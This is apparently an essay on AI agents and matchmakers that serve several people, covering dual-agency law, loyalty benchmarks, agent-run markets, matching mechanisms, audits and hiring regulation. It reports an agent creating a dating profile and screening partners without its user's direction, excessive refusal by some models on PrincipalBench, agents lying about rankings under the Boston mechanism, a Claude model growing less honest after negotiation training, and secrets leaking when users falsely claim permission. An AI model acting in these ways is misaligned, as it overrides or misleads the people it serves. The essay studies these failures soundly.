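An AI that serves both Alice and Ben can be discreet, candid and impartial, but it can't be fully loyal to either of them.

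### What estate agents owe each side

Estate agents have long had this problem. In New York, an agent who acts for one side owes that client duties including undivided loyalty, confidentiality and full disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Disclosure regarding real estate agency relationship; form*, a broker may act for both buyer and seller, or both landlord and tenant, only if both give informed consent in writing. The broker must explain that by consenting, both clients give up their right to undivided loyalty.

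The broker can also assign a different salesperson to each side. Each salesperson then argues for their own client, but must still explain that they can't offer undivided loyalty because both work under the same broker. The hiring service Jack & Jill has a similar structure, with one AI agent for candidates (Jack) and another for employers (Jill). If New York's property rules applied to recruiting, the company would have to tell candidates that Jack can't offer them undivided loyalty.

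California passed the first state law on this kind of dual agency in 1986. Before that, most agents in a sale worked for the seller, and buyers didn't always realise it. Courts could cancel a sale if an agent had secretly acted for both sides, even if the person who complained had lost nothing.

Under section 2079.21 of the California Civil Code, a dual agent may not pass on one side's confidential information without that side's express permission. Confidential information includes the client's finances, motives and bargaining position, such as a seller's willingness to accept less than the listed price. But the agent must tell both sides about anything that materially affects the property's value or desirability.

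The state's highest court applied the duty to disclose in *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Company* (2016). A salesman for the seller of a Malibu house gave the buyer, Hiroshi Horiike, a flyer advertising about 15,000 square feet of living areas. The building permit listed a 9,224-square-foot house and a 746-square-foot guest house. Horiike's own saleswoman worked for the same firm as the seller's salesman. The court held that the seller's salesman owed Horiike the same duty to investigate and disclose that the firm did.

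These rules work for houses because the facts about a house are mostly separate from the seller's motives. In dating, the client is also what is on offer. A dual agent should keep Ben's planned move quiet because it is a private plan, but should also disclose it because it affects how desirable he is as a match. An AI matchmaker can't simply copy the estate agents' rules. It has to decide which facts about a person to disclose and which to keep private, and tell users before they start talking.

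Signed consent is also weak evidence that someone understands dual agency. Horiike signed three disclosure forms and still had to go to court to find out what the seller's salesman owed him. If a dating app put its consent to dual agency on page nine of its terms, users would agree to it without understanding it.

### AI agents under agency law

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that computer science has neglected two central concerns of agency law, loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instructions, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. A dating agent would do much the same if it steered Alice towards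 a man because he was about to cancel his subscription.

The people on the other side need to know that they're dealing with an agent and whom it represents, so they can decide whether to continue and whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train agents to be loyal and to disclose whom they act for, in addition to the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

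They also warn against treating software like a human agent. Courts can penalize a disloyal human agent, and that threat helps keep human agents honest. Software has nothing to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on a company.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should take instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't direct it to work against their basic interests. When several people use Claude together, the operator can give them authority over different matters. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people who aren't its principals, such as the other party in a negotiation, whose interests it doesn't represent.

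The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Riedl and Desai discuss, ranks the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Instructions inside a quoted message or a web page have no authority by default, which should stop Alice's agent from obeying a message from Ben's agent. If two instructions come from the same level, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but if Alice and Ben are both users of the same AI, it would favour whoever spoke last.

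Both documents work fairly well for an office assistant or a personal negotiator, but an operator that wants one model to treat Alice and Ben as equals has to supply its own rule for weighing their preferences.

### How well one model serves several people

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They describe the task as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with weights that somebody else has set. The action must also obey rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. The benchmark has three tests:

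- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might tell the model to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue. The model must decide which requests to follow and then carry them out.
- **Access control.** The model guards something like a salary database. It must help authorised people and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim to have permission.
- **Scheduling.** The model must find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend, and ask for any availability that people haven't given.

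Four of the stronger models scored as follows, out of 100:

| Model | Choosing which requests to follow | Carrying them out | Protecting private data | Helping authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

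GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret but often failed to give people answers they were entitled to. The models were also less reliable when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for carrying out requests was 94.2 when they were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted.

The most worrying result for a matchmaker is that secrets became less safe as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Alice might talk to her matchmaker for months, and she could easily claim that Ben had agreed to let it tell her everything. Newer models may do better, but a service could also avoid the risk by giving Ben's private answers only to the part of the system that chooses pairs, and not to the part that talks to Alice.

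Yang and colleagues point out that Muses-Bench tests whether a model follows stated rules rather than how it weighs equal users against each other. In the first test, rank settles every conflict. In the scheduling test, everyone has equal weight, but a time fails if it doesn't suit every required person, so the model never has to trade one person's gain against another's loss. A model could get full marks and still be unable to judge sensibly whether to introduce Alice to Ben.

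### An agent for each person

If Alice and Ben each had their own agent, neither agent would have to weigh Alice's preferences against Ben's. Ben's agent would keep his secret, and Alice's would try to learn it.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether models can be loyal in this way. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 situations in which an agent acts for a principal and talks to a counterparty who wants something different. Suppose the principal is selling a car for $15,000 and would secretly take $12,000. The agent can fail in six ways:

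- It reveals the $12,000 limit.
- It gives in when the buyer threatens to walk away.
- It hints that the seller is desperate.
- It writes the limit into the advertisement.
- It gives away what a third person said in confidence, for instance when the principal is a mediator.
- It refuses a reasonable request from the seller herself, such as summarising her own notes.

The last failure is counted so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. Of the 13 models, nine failed in fewer than a fifth of cases on average, and GLM-4.6 failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%. These three leaked in only 3% of cases but wrongly refused in 67%. The nine better models leaked in 12% and wrongly refused in 14%.

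Li and Shi wrote instructions to make agents more loyal, such as to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify, and to refuse without saying what it is refusing to discuss. The instructions cut one model's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but they didn't help the three models that already refused too much. They also led agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger. This happened in nine of 12 cases designed to provoke it, and labelling each message with its intended reader cut that to three.

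Neither these instructions nor several kinds of training produced a model that both leaked and refused very little. Li and Shi think this trade-off is built into the problem, and they cite a similar one at Anthropic. Training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

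In dating, even an agent that never leaks may not be able to keep Ben's secret. Suppose 80 of 100 men plan to stay in the city and 20 plan to leave. Alice's agent asks every man's agent which he plans to do. Of the men who are staying, 70 let their agents answer, and none of the men who are leaving do. That leaves 30 silent men, 20 of whom are leaving, so a silent man has a two-thirds chance of leaving. The other ten then have good reason to let their agents answer too, and once they do, only the men who are leaving are silent. Economists call this unravelling. It is good for Alice here, but it would work the same way for an illness, a past divorce or a criminal record.

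### Training agents to be loyal

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says a loyal agent should resist false information that would distort its decisions, as well as keep its principal's secrets. PrincipalBench mostly leaves out the first requirement. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. In other cases, it changed its financial advice in response to fake endorsements and false urgency.

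To reduce leaks, they had the agent practise against another language model, which tried to work out the principal's secrets from each reply. The agent's reward was

U − 0.5L,

where U measures how far the reply advances the principal's task and L is the share of the private information that it gives away, with serious secrets counting for more. Both run from 0 to 1. A refusal that achieves nothing and leaks nothing scores 0. A reply that does the whole job but gives everything away scores 0.5, and one that does two-thirds of the job and gives nothing away scores 0.67. The formula therefore punishes empty refusals more than leaks, which may be wrong for someone whose secret is dangerous.

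The training worked well on the researchers' own tests. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked 6% of the private information after training, down from 37%, and became slightly more useful. At most 3.1% of replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training, so the models don't seem to have avoided leaks by lying more.

Training cut an even smaller model's wrongful refusals on PrincipalBench from 42% of cases to 11%, and its leaks from 12% to 10%. The fall in leaks is about two cases out of 108, so nearly all the improvement came from refusing less. Training can therefore bring a poor model much closer to the best ones, but this result doesn't show that the trade-off between leaks and wrongful refusals has gone. One of Li and Shi's own trained models leaked in 7 of 108 cases and wrongly refused in 15, compared with about 11 and 12 for this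 model.

Huang and colleagues excluded cases where the law or an institution requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. Their definition of loyalty suits haggling better than dating, because hagglers expect each other to hide their limits. If Ben's agent hides that he is moving, it follows his wishes but may not serve his interests, since Alice will find out within six months. A good friend would keep the secret but advise him to tell her.

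### When one person has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents did all the bargaining. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and closed deals without checking back with the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

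The company ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one.

People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

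The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants' ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A survey this small could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But these people could compare their results from all four runs, while someone in a real market would see only one result and have even less reason to suspect that their agent was weak.

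If better agents cost more, separate representation could become a version of the rule that whoever pays comes first. A tenant with a free agent would pay slightly more rent for years than a neighbour with a paid one, and think it fair.

### Agents inside a clearinghouse

Instead of haggling, agents could submit their principals' rankings to a central procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared the two approaches in small markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. The agents used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned each agent its preferences and ran each version of the market 100 times.

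| How the agents matched | Share of runs with a stable matching |
|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every version |
| Talking to partners drawn at random each round | At most 60% in any version |
| Talking to partners the proposers chose | Mostly below 70%, but 99% to 100% in three versions |

So free negotiation can work when agents choose whom to approach, but it was much less reliable.

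AI agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance, which gives proposers no reason to lie. The agents submitted their true rankings about 95% of the time, while only about 55% of human participants did so in an earlier experiment with the same instructions. Under the Boston mechanism, which can reward lying because it makes each acceptance final immediately, many agents lied and often gained by it.

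That last result matters because deferred acceptance removes the incentive to lie only for the proposing side. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, only the proposers submitted rankings, so it doesn't show what agents for the other side would do. If agents can recognize when a false list helps them under the Boston mechanism, those on the receiving side might learn to do the same under deferred acceptance. The experiment made such lying as easy as possible by giving every agent everyone's preferences, and a real operator could make it harder by keeping the lists secret.

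### When everyone has an agent

An agent can write to a thousand people almost as easily as to one. Suppose a service has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each man writes to five women a week. The average woman gets five messages. If every man has an agent that writes to everybody, each woman gets 1,000. Her own agent can read them all, but she still has time for only one or two dates. She also loses some useful information, because a message no longer shows that a man was interested enough to write it.

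*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, gives some idea of how agents behave in large groups, using a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one.

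In dating, a bias like this would reward men whose agents write first, regardless of who the men are. Deferred acceptance removes that advantage because the order in which proposals arrive doesn't affect the final matching.

A service that doesn't want a clearinghouse could make signals of interest scarce again. In *Propose with a Rose?*, Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle (2015) studied a Korean dating event where participants could attach a virtual rose to a few of their proposals. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by about 20%. An AI agent could write a thousand charming messages for Ben, but if he had only two roses, it would have to ask him who should get them.

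### Consent before the first message

MoltMatch, a site where AI agents look for dates for people, showed how easily an agent can act without consulting the person it represents. In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported that Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, had set up a general-purpose agent to explore what it could do. The agent made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening possible partners without his explicit direction. Luo said he was looking for love, but the profile didn't show who he was. AFP also found a popular profile that used photos of a Malaysian model who had never agreed to it.

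Agency law allows an agent to do what it reasonably believes its task requires. If someone asks an agent to send a document overnight, it can choose the courier. But few people would think that permission to explore includes permission to start dating. The women who saw Luo's profile also had grounds for complaint, since they could reasonably assume that a man on a dating site had chosen to be there.

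A person can want an agent to search for partners without wanting it to publish a profile, reveal a particular fact or accept a date. The agent should ask separately about each of these, at least the first time. This would slow it down and annoy some users who wanted an agent to handle these decisions for them, but that is much less harmful than a stranger arriving for a date the user never agreed to. The agents in Project Deal closed sales without asking. That was acceptable for a low-stakes purchase like 19 ping-pong balls, but Anthropic still said that it didn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

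### Which arrangement suits which market

Kidney exchange should keep a single system for everyone. Patients have little to bargain over, and if each had a persuasive agent, the agents would compete for priority without making more kidneys available. A patient may still need someone to explain the options or challenge a mistake, but that person doesn't have to influence the matching.

Dating also seems to suit a single matchmaker, at least for deciding whom to introduce, because the matchmaker has to consider both people's wishes and there isn't much to negotiate before a first date. The operator should say clearly that the matchmaker works for both sides, and explain which answers it will share, which it will use without sharing and which it will ignore. Alice and Ben could each have a separate agent for private advice. Ben's agent could help him work out how to tell Alice about the move,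 and it would have no reason to keep anything from him for her sake.

The case for separate agents is strongest in hiring and renting, because money changes hands. Suppose a candidate would accept $60,000 and the employer would pay up to $75,000. An AI with both figures can't suggest a salary without deciding how to divide the $15,000 difference between them. Even if it is designed to be fair, the employer is probably its only paying customer, which gives the company running it a reason to favor the employer. A candidate's agent should therefore come from a different company, or at least from one that earns nothing extra when she accepts a lower salary.

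Having an independent agent won't help a job seeker much if the employer's agent is far better. Public employment services, trade unions and tenants' groups could offer people a strong agent at little or no cost, as legal aid does with lawyers. Where many similar posts open at the same time, as with medical residencies, the agents could submit rankings to a clearinghouse instead of negotiating, which would make a more persuasive or persistent agent much less of an advantage.

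## Training and auditing an AI matchmaker

A developer who has decided whom a matchmaker should serve still has to turn that decision into something software can learn. Most matchmakers learn from a log of past events. The developer picks one kind of event to count as success, called the label, and trains a model to predict it. The system then ranks people by the predictions. Suppose a dating service has shown women like Maya 1,000 profiles of each of three kinds of man:

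| | She opened his profile | Both said yes | They went on a date | Still together after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men like Leo, the drummer | 300 | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Men like Omar, the surgeon | 200 | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| Men like Daniel, the nurse | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 |

A model trained on clicks would show Maya men like Leo first and men like Daniel last. A model trained on lasting couples would reverse that order, and one trained on matches or dates would start with men like Omar.

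If Maya wants a lasting relationship, the outcome in the last column is the best label, but it is rare and takes a long time to observe. Luck could partly explain a difference of ten couples to three, but not one of 300 clicks to 100. Hiring has the same problem. In the first of the two French experiments described earlier, Bied and colleagues showed job seekers 189,470 recommendations and could trace only three hires to them.

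The choice of label greatly changed how vacancies ranked in that study. The hiring model's top vacancy for a job seeker ranked 2,027th, on average, when the researchers sorted vacancies by the job seeker's own search criteria. The vacancy that best fitted those criteria ranked 4,403rd in the hiring model's order.

Bied and colleagues found a way to approximate a job seeker's welfare from two labels that are easier to collect. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

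p × −log(1 − a),

where a is the chance that she applies and p is the chance that an application succeeds. Suppose she would apply for job A with probability 80% and for job B with probability 20%, and her applications would succeed 10% and 45% of the time. Ranking by predicted hires puts B first (9% against 8%), but the formula puts A first (0.16 against 0.10). It treats a very high application rate as a sign that the job is worth far more to her than the effort of applying. This depends on an assumption about how tastes vary, and on job seekers having a realistic idea of their chances.

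### Whose reactions count, and how much

*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes the labels used to train three LinkedIn products. For ordinary job recommendations, the label is whether a member applied. The tool that suggests candidates to recruiters also uses whether the candidate answered the recruiter's message. A list for paying members uses whether a recruiter contacted them after they applied. None of these labels records whether the match later suited the employee or the employer.

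Training can also give one side more weight by accident. Suppose a dating app's log contains nine million swipes by men and one million by women. If every swipe counts equally in training, a small improvement in predicting men's choices reduces the total error nine times as much as the same improvement in predicting women's. The model will therefore probably learn men's tastes better than women's.

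Other weights are deliberate. In the score that Bied and colleagues based on the French employment service's criteria, matching the job seeker's occupation counts for 0.332 of the total, and meeting their minimum wage counts for 0.066. Occupation therefore has about five times the weight of pay, regardless of the job seeker's own priorities.

A developer must also decide which requirements the system may never trade off against other preferences. If the software subtracts points from men outside Maya's age limit, Sam will still appear on her list whenever his other points are high enough. If it removes those men before ranking anyone, he won't appear at all. The software should apply refusals, blocked accounts and legal prohibitions before ranking, and most other preferences can go into the score.

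### Why ordinary experiments mislead

Companies usually test a new ranking by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. Suppose 200 men compete for 100 women, each of whom has time for one man. Under the old ranking, each half of the men gets 50 matches. When one half gets better recommendations from the new ranking, the split becomes 60–40. That half now gets 50% more matches than the other, but there are still only 100 matches in total. If the service gives the new ranking to everyone, the advantage disappears, because the extra matches came from the other half.

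Researchers call this interference, meaning that one person's treatment changes another person's result. It can also hide a real improvement. If the new ranking steers half the men away from the busiest women, the other half will also get more replies from those women. Both halves then do better, and the test finds little difference between them. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly studied the size of such errors, and much less their effect on the decision to launch.

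Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, ran into a related difficulty on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese hiring platform where recruiters send job seekers messages called scouts. The old system ranked job seekers by the chance that a recruiter would scout them multiplied by the chance that they would reply. The new one ranked job seekers higher if they had recently received fewer than three scouts and had a reasonable chance of a match. About 3,000 recruiters used each version for four weeks.

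The job seekers whom the new version showed to recruiters had about 4% lower odds of becoming inactive, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers randomised recruiters but measured job seekers, and roughly 70% of the job seekers in each group had also appeared in the other. This overlap would tend to hide an effect. Ute and colleagues repeated the analysis with job seekers who had appeared in only one group and got a similar result (about 5% lower odds, again not significant). But those job seekers had probably been shown to fewer recruiters and may not be typical.

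There are several remedies, each with its own cost:

- **Test on the scarcer side.** With 900 men and 100 women, a woman who does better takes little from other women, because men are plentiful. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, randomising the scarcer side removes the main part of the error, while randomising the other side can leave it in place. The proof assumes that only one side has preferences, which fits holiday lets better than dating.
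- **Randomise both sides at once.** The service can then compare pairs in which both people have the new feature with pairs in which neither does, and use the mixed pairs to correct for competition. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) shows that this method underestimates small effects and that a simpler one overestimates them, so the truth should lie between the two.
- **Randomise whole regions or clusters.** People then compete mostly with others who have the same ranking. David Holtz and colleagues (2025) tried this at Airbnb with a fee increase and clusters of similar homes. They found that at least a fifth of the effect in an ordinary test was due to interference. The drawback is that an operator has few regions, as in CoupLink's two-area trial.
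- **Alternate periods.** The service uses the new ranking one week and the old one the next, so everyone competes under the same rule at any given time. This works fairly well for counting first dates. It works badly for retention, because someone who leaves in week six has used both rankings.

An operator could also split its users into two closed markets, but each person would then have half as many possible partners. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) is about estimating that kind of loss.

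### Testing a ranking on old data

Live experiments are slow, and they expose people to rankings that may be worse. Off-policy evaluation uses the log from the old ranking to estimate how well a new one would have done. Suppose the old system had a 10% chance of recommending Ana, a job seeker, to a certain company, and the new one would have a 30% chance. Each recorded match between them then counts three times. This gives the right answer on average if the old system had some chance of recommending every relevant pair, but the estimates vary widely because matches are rare and a single one with a large weight can decide the result.

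Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets*, reduced this noise by using data from the step before a match. Companies send many more scouts than job seekers answer, so the log has more data on scouts than on matches. One of their methods, DiPS, reweights each scout and multiplies the weight by a model's estimate of the chance that the job seeker will reply. If a company scouted Ana, the scout has a weight of 3, and the model gives her a 10% chance of replying, DiPS counts 0.3 matches. The plain method counts 3 if she replied and 0 if she didn't. Another method, DPR, starts with a model's forecast of all the matches and uses the weighted scouts to correct it.

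In most of the simulations, both methods had smaller errors than the standard ones. On data from a real experiment at Wantedly Visit, DPR's estimates were clearly closest to the true number of matches for most sample sizes. But DiPS and the plain method identified the better of the two rankings more reliably than DPR did. Hayashi and colleagues explain that the plain method overestimated the new ranking, which was in fact better. A method that always favoured the new ranking would also have got this right, so the result is weak evidence about which method companies should use to choose between rankings.

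Off-policy evaluation can't assess pairs that the old system never showed. If no man over 40 has ever appeared on Maya's list, the log contains nothing about how she would react to Sam. The method also adds up matches one company at a time, so it doesn't account for a new ranking that sends twenty scouts to someone who can answer only three. It seems best for discarding bad rankings before a regional test of the rest.

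### Language models as matchmakers

A language model that can interview users may not be able to choose their matches reliably. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, asked seven models for stable matchings in markets with 10, 20 or 50 people on each side. With 50 on each side and varied tastes, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 8% of the time and the others never did.

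Repairing a matching was no easier. When the researchers supplied a matching that had a single blocking pair, drawn from one of these large, varied markets, no model fixed it more than 4% of the time, and the models often returned matchings with more blocking pairs. When everyone on one side had the same ranking, the best model fixed 28%. Extra training raised one model's success to 100% in the two smaller markets but left it at zero in the largest.

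The best models had little trouble reading the preference lists, although the two weakest got more than 40% of questions about them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 99.7% of questions about who preferred whom. But deferred acceptance with 50 people on each side and random preferences takes roughly 225 proposals, and each proposal requires at least two such readings. At 99.7% accuracy, a model would complete 450 readings without a mistake only about a quarter of the time.

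Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and again found that success fell quickly as markets grew. They also set harder problems in which people could be indifferent between partners, so the strictest kinds of stable matching sometimes didn't exist. The two models that received feedback on their mistakes barely improved at matching, mostly because they had declared the problem impossible and had no answer to correct. Models that could write code did better in small markets by trying every possibility, but their programs were too slow for larger markets.

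All these models are now well behind the best, and a current model could very probably write a correct deferred acceptance program in seconds. That is still a reason to have the program, rather than the model, compute the match. The program runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can check the result against the submitted lists.

A language model is more useful for producing those lists, because it can ask follow-up questions and record exceptions. Its main weakness is that it may fill gaps without saying so. If Maya prefers musicians to bankers and non-smokers to smokers, she could still prefer either a musician who smokes or a banker who doesn't. When Hosseini and colleagues asked models similar questions about bundles of items, the models almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even over one with 20 items, and rarely mentioned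 that they were making an assumption. Letting them write code didn't help, because they wrote the assumption into the program.

Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped, although Claude then sometimes chose it when the answer was clear. A matchmaker could record missing preferences as unknown and work out which of them would affect the match. It would then need to ask Maya about the smoking musician only if she might be matched with him or the banker.

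### Six measures for an audit

An auditor who wants to know whose preferences a matchmaker serves could start with these measures:

| Measure | Data needed | How an operator could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare by side | Ratings from both people after each meeting, and from users who had none | Ask only people who have just had a good date |
| Blocking pairs among people never shown to each other | A random sample of such pairs, whom the auditor introduces | Put everyone at the bottom of everyone's list once, so that no pair counts as unshown |
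| Envy | Everyone's places in other people's lists, and the chance of a match for each pair | Use a model that predicts nobody wants the least popular users, so better places seem worthless to them |
| Exposure by group | Views at each position in a list, and users' group membership | Show the group to inactive users or to people who will never say yes |
| Exchange of the two sides' labels | Access to the system with invented users | Recognise the invented users and treat them differently |
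| Departures after success and in frustration | Reasons for leaving, and a follow-up of people who give none | Preselect "I met someone" on the exit form |

**Welfare by side.** Researchers often define a platform's social welfare as its expected number of matches, as Tomita does. But every match adds one to each side's total, so this figure can't show whether one side is doing worse. If 80% of employers but only 40% of employees are happy with a match six months later, the platform can find that out only by surveying both sides.

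**Blocking pairs.** Suppose a service has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the auditor picks 2,000 pairs whom the service has never shown to each other. In six of them, both people say they would rather meet each other than anyone the service has suggested. At that rate, 0.3%, the service may have missed about 3,000 of the million possible pairs, or three for each user. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to six or seven per user. The auditor should leave out pairs whom a user's own filters exclude, because keeping Sam off Maya's list isn't a mistake if she asked for it.

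An auditor should expect to find some envy. Tomita and Yokoyama mention a looser standard that ignores any envy that would disappear if the envied person had one fewer match. Calculating envy relies on the operator's predictions, so the auditor should check them by showing a few unpopular users to people chosen at random.

Measuring exposure by group requires information on race, religion or disability that many services don't hold. Gaming of this measure is easier to spot if the auditor counts replies as well as views.

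**Swapping labels.** The auditor enters an invented market, such as the three men and three women from the stable-matching example, and then enters the same people again with the sexes swapped. If the service runs deferred acceptance with men proposing, the group labeled "men" gets its first choices both times. If it picks the second-choice matching, everyone keeps the same partner. A difference between the two results isn't always wrong, since a hiring service may have good reason to let candidates propose, but the operator should be able to explain it. The test can miss bias in the service's predictions because the auditor supplies the preferences.

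**Departures.** Wantedly's researchers counted everyone who didn't log in for four weeks as lost, including anyone who had found a job. Asking people why they left is better, but not everyone answers. Suppose 1,000 people leave a dating service and 300 give a reason, of whom 180 say they have met someone. The true success rate is between 18%, if none of the other 700 met anyone, and 88%, if they all did, but the operator can advertise 60% by counting only the people who answered. Phoning a random 100 of those 700 would narrow the range a great deal.

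### New York's bias audits

The law requires much less than this. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must have the tool tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

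If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of the men and half of the women do, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, meaning they are equal, but an employer who interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. An employer can argue, for example, that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than any other factor.

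Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83% of them, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each ratio, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it puts all the applicants with missing data in the same group. When they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8. A few audits were close to meaningless, including one that used randomly generated scores for invented applicants.

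The city has done little to enforce the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. When the staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

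Even a perfect audit under this law would leave out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday. It would also miss people who never saw the vacancy and wouldn't show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Illinois has gone further in one respect, since its Human Rights Act has, from January 2026, banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

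### European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies software for recruitment, selection and promotion as high-risk. Its developers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, which gives vendors a reason to release early. Systems for public authorities, such as a national employment service, must comply by August 2030.

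The same amendment could help dating apps. Orrick reports that developers of systems outside the high-risk category may now also use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and they have first considered alternatives such as synthetic data. Breeze may therefore have a lawful way to measure the disparity it suspected in 2023, although the amendment doesn't require any company to check for bias.

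A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers recommender transparency. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must state in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as LinkedIn, must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. A dating app could meet the disclosure rule by stating truthfully that it ranks people by distance, recent activity and the chance of a match. Sam still wouldn't know how many women had seen his profile, and Maya wouldn't know whether "a match" meant a reply, a date or a relationship.
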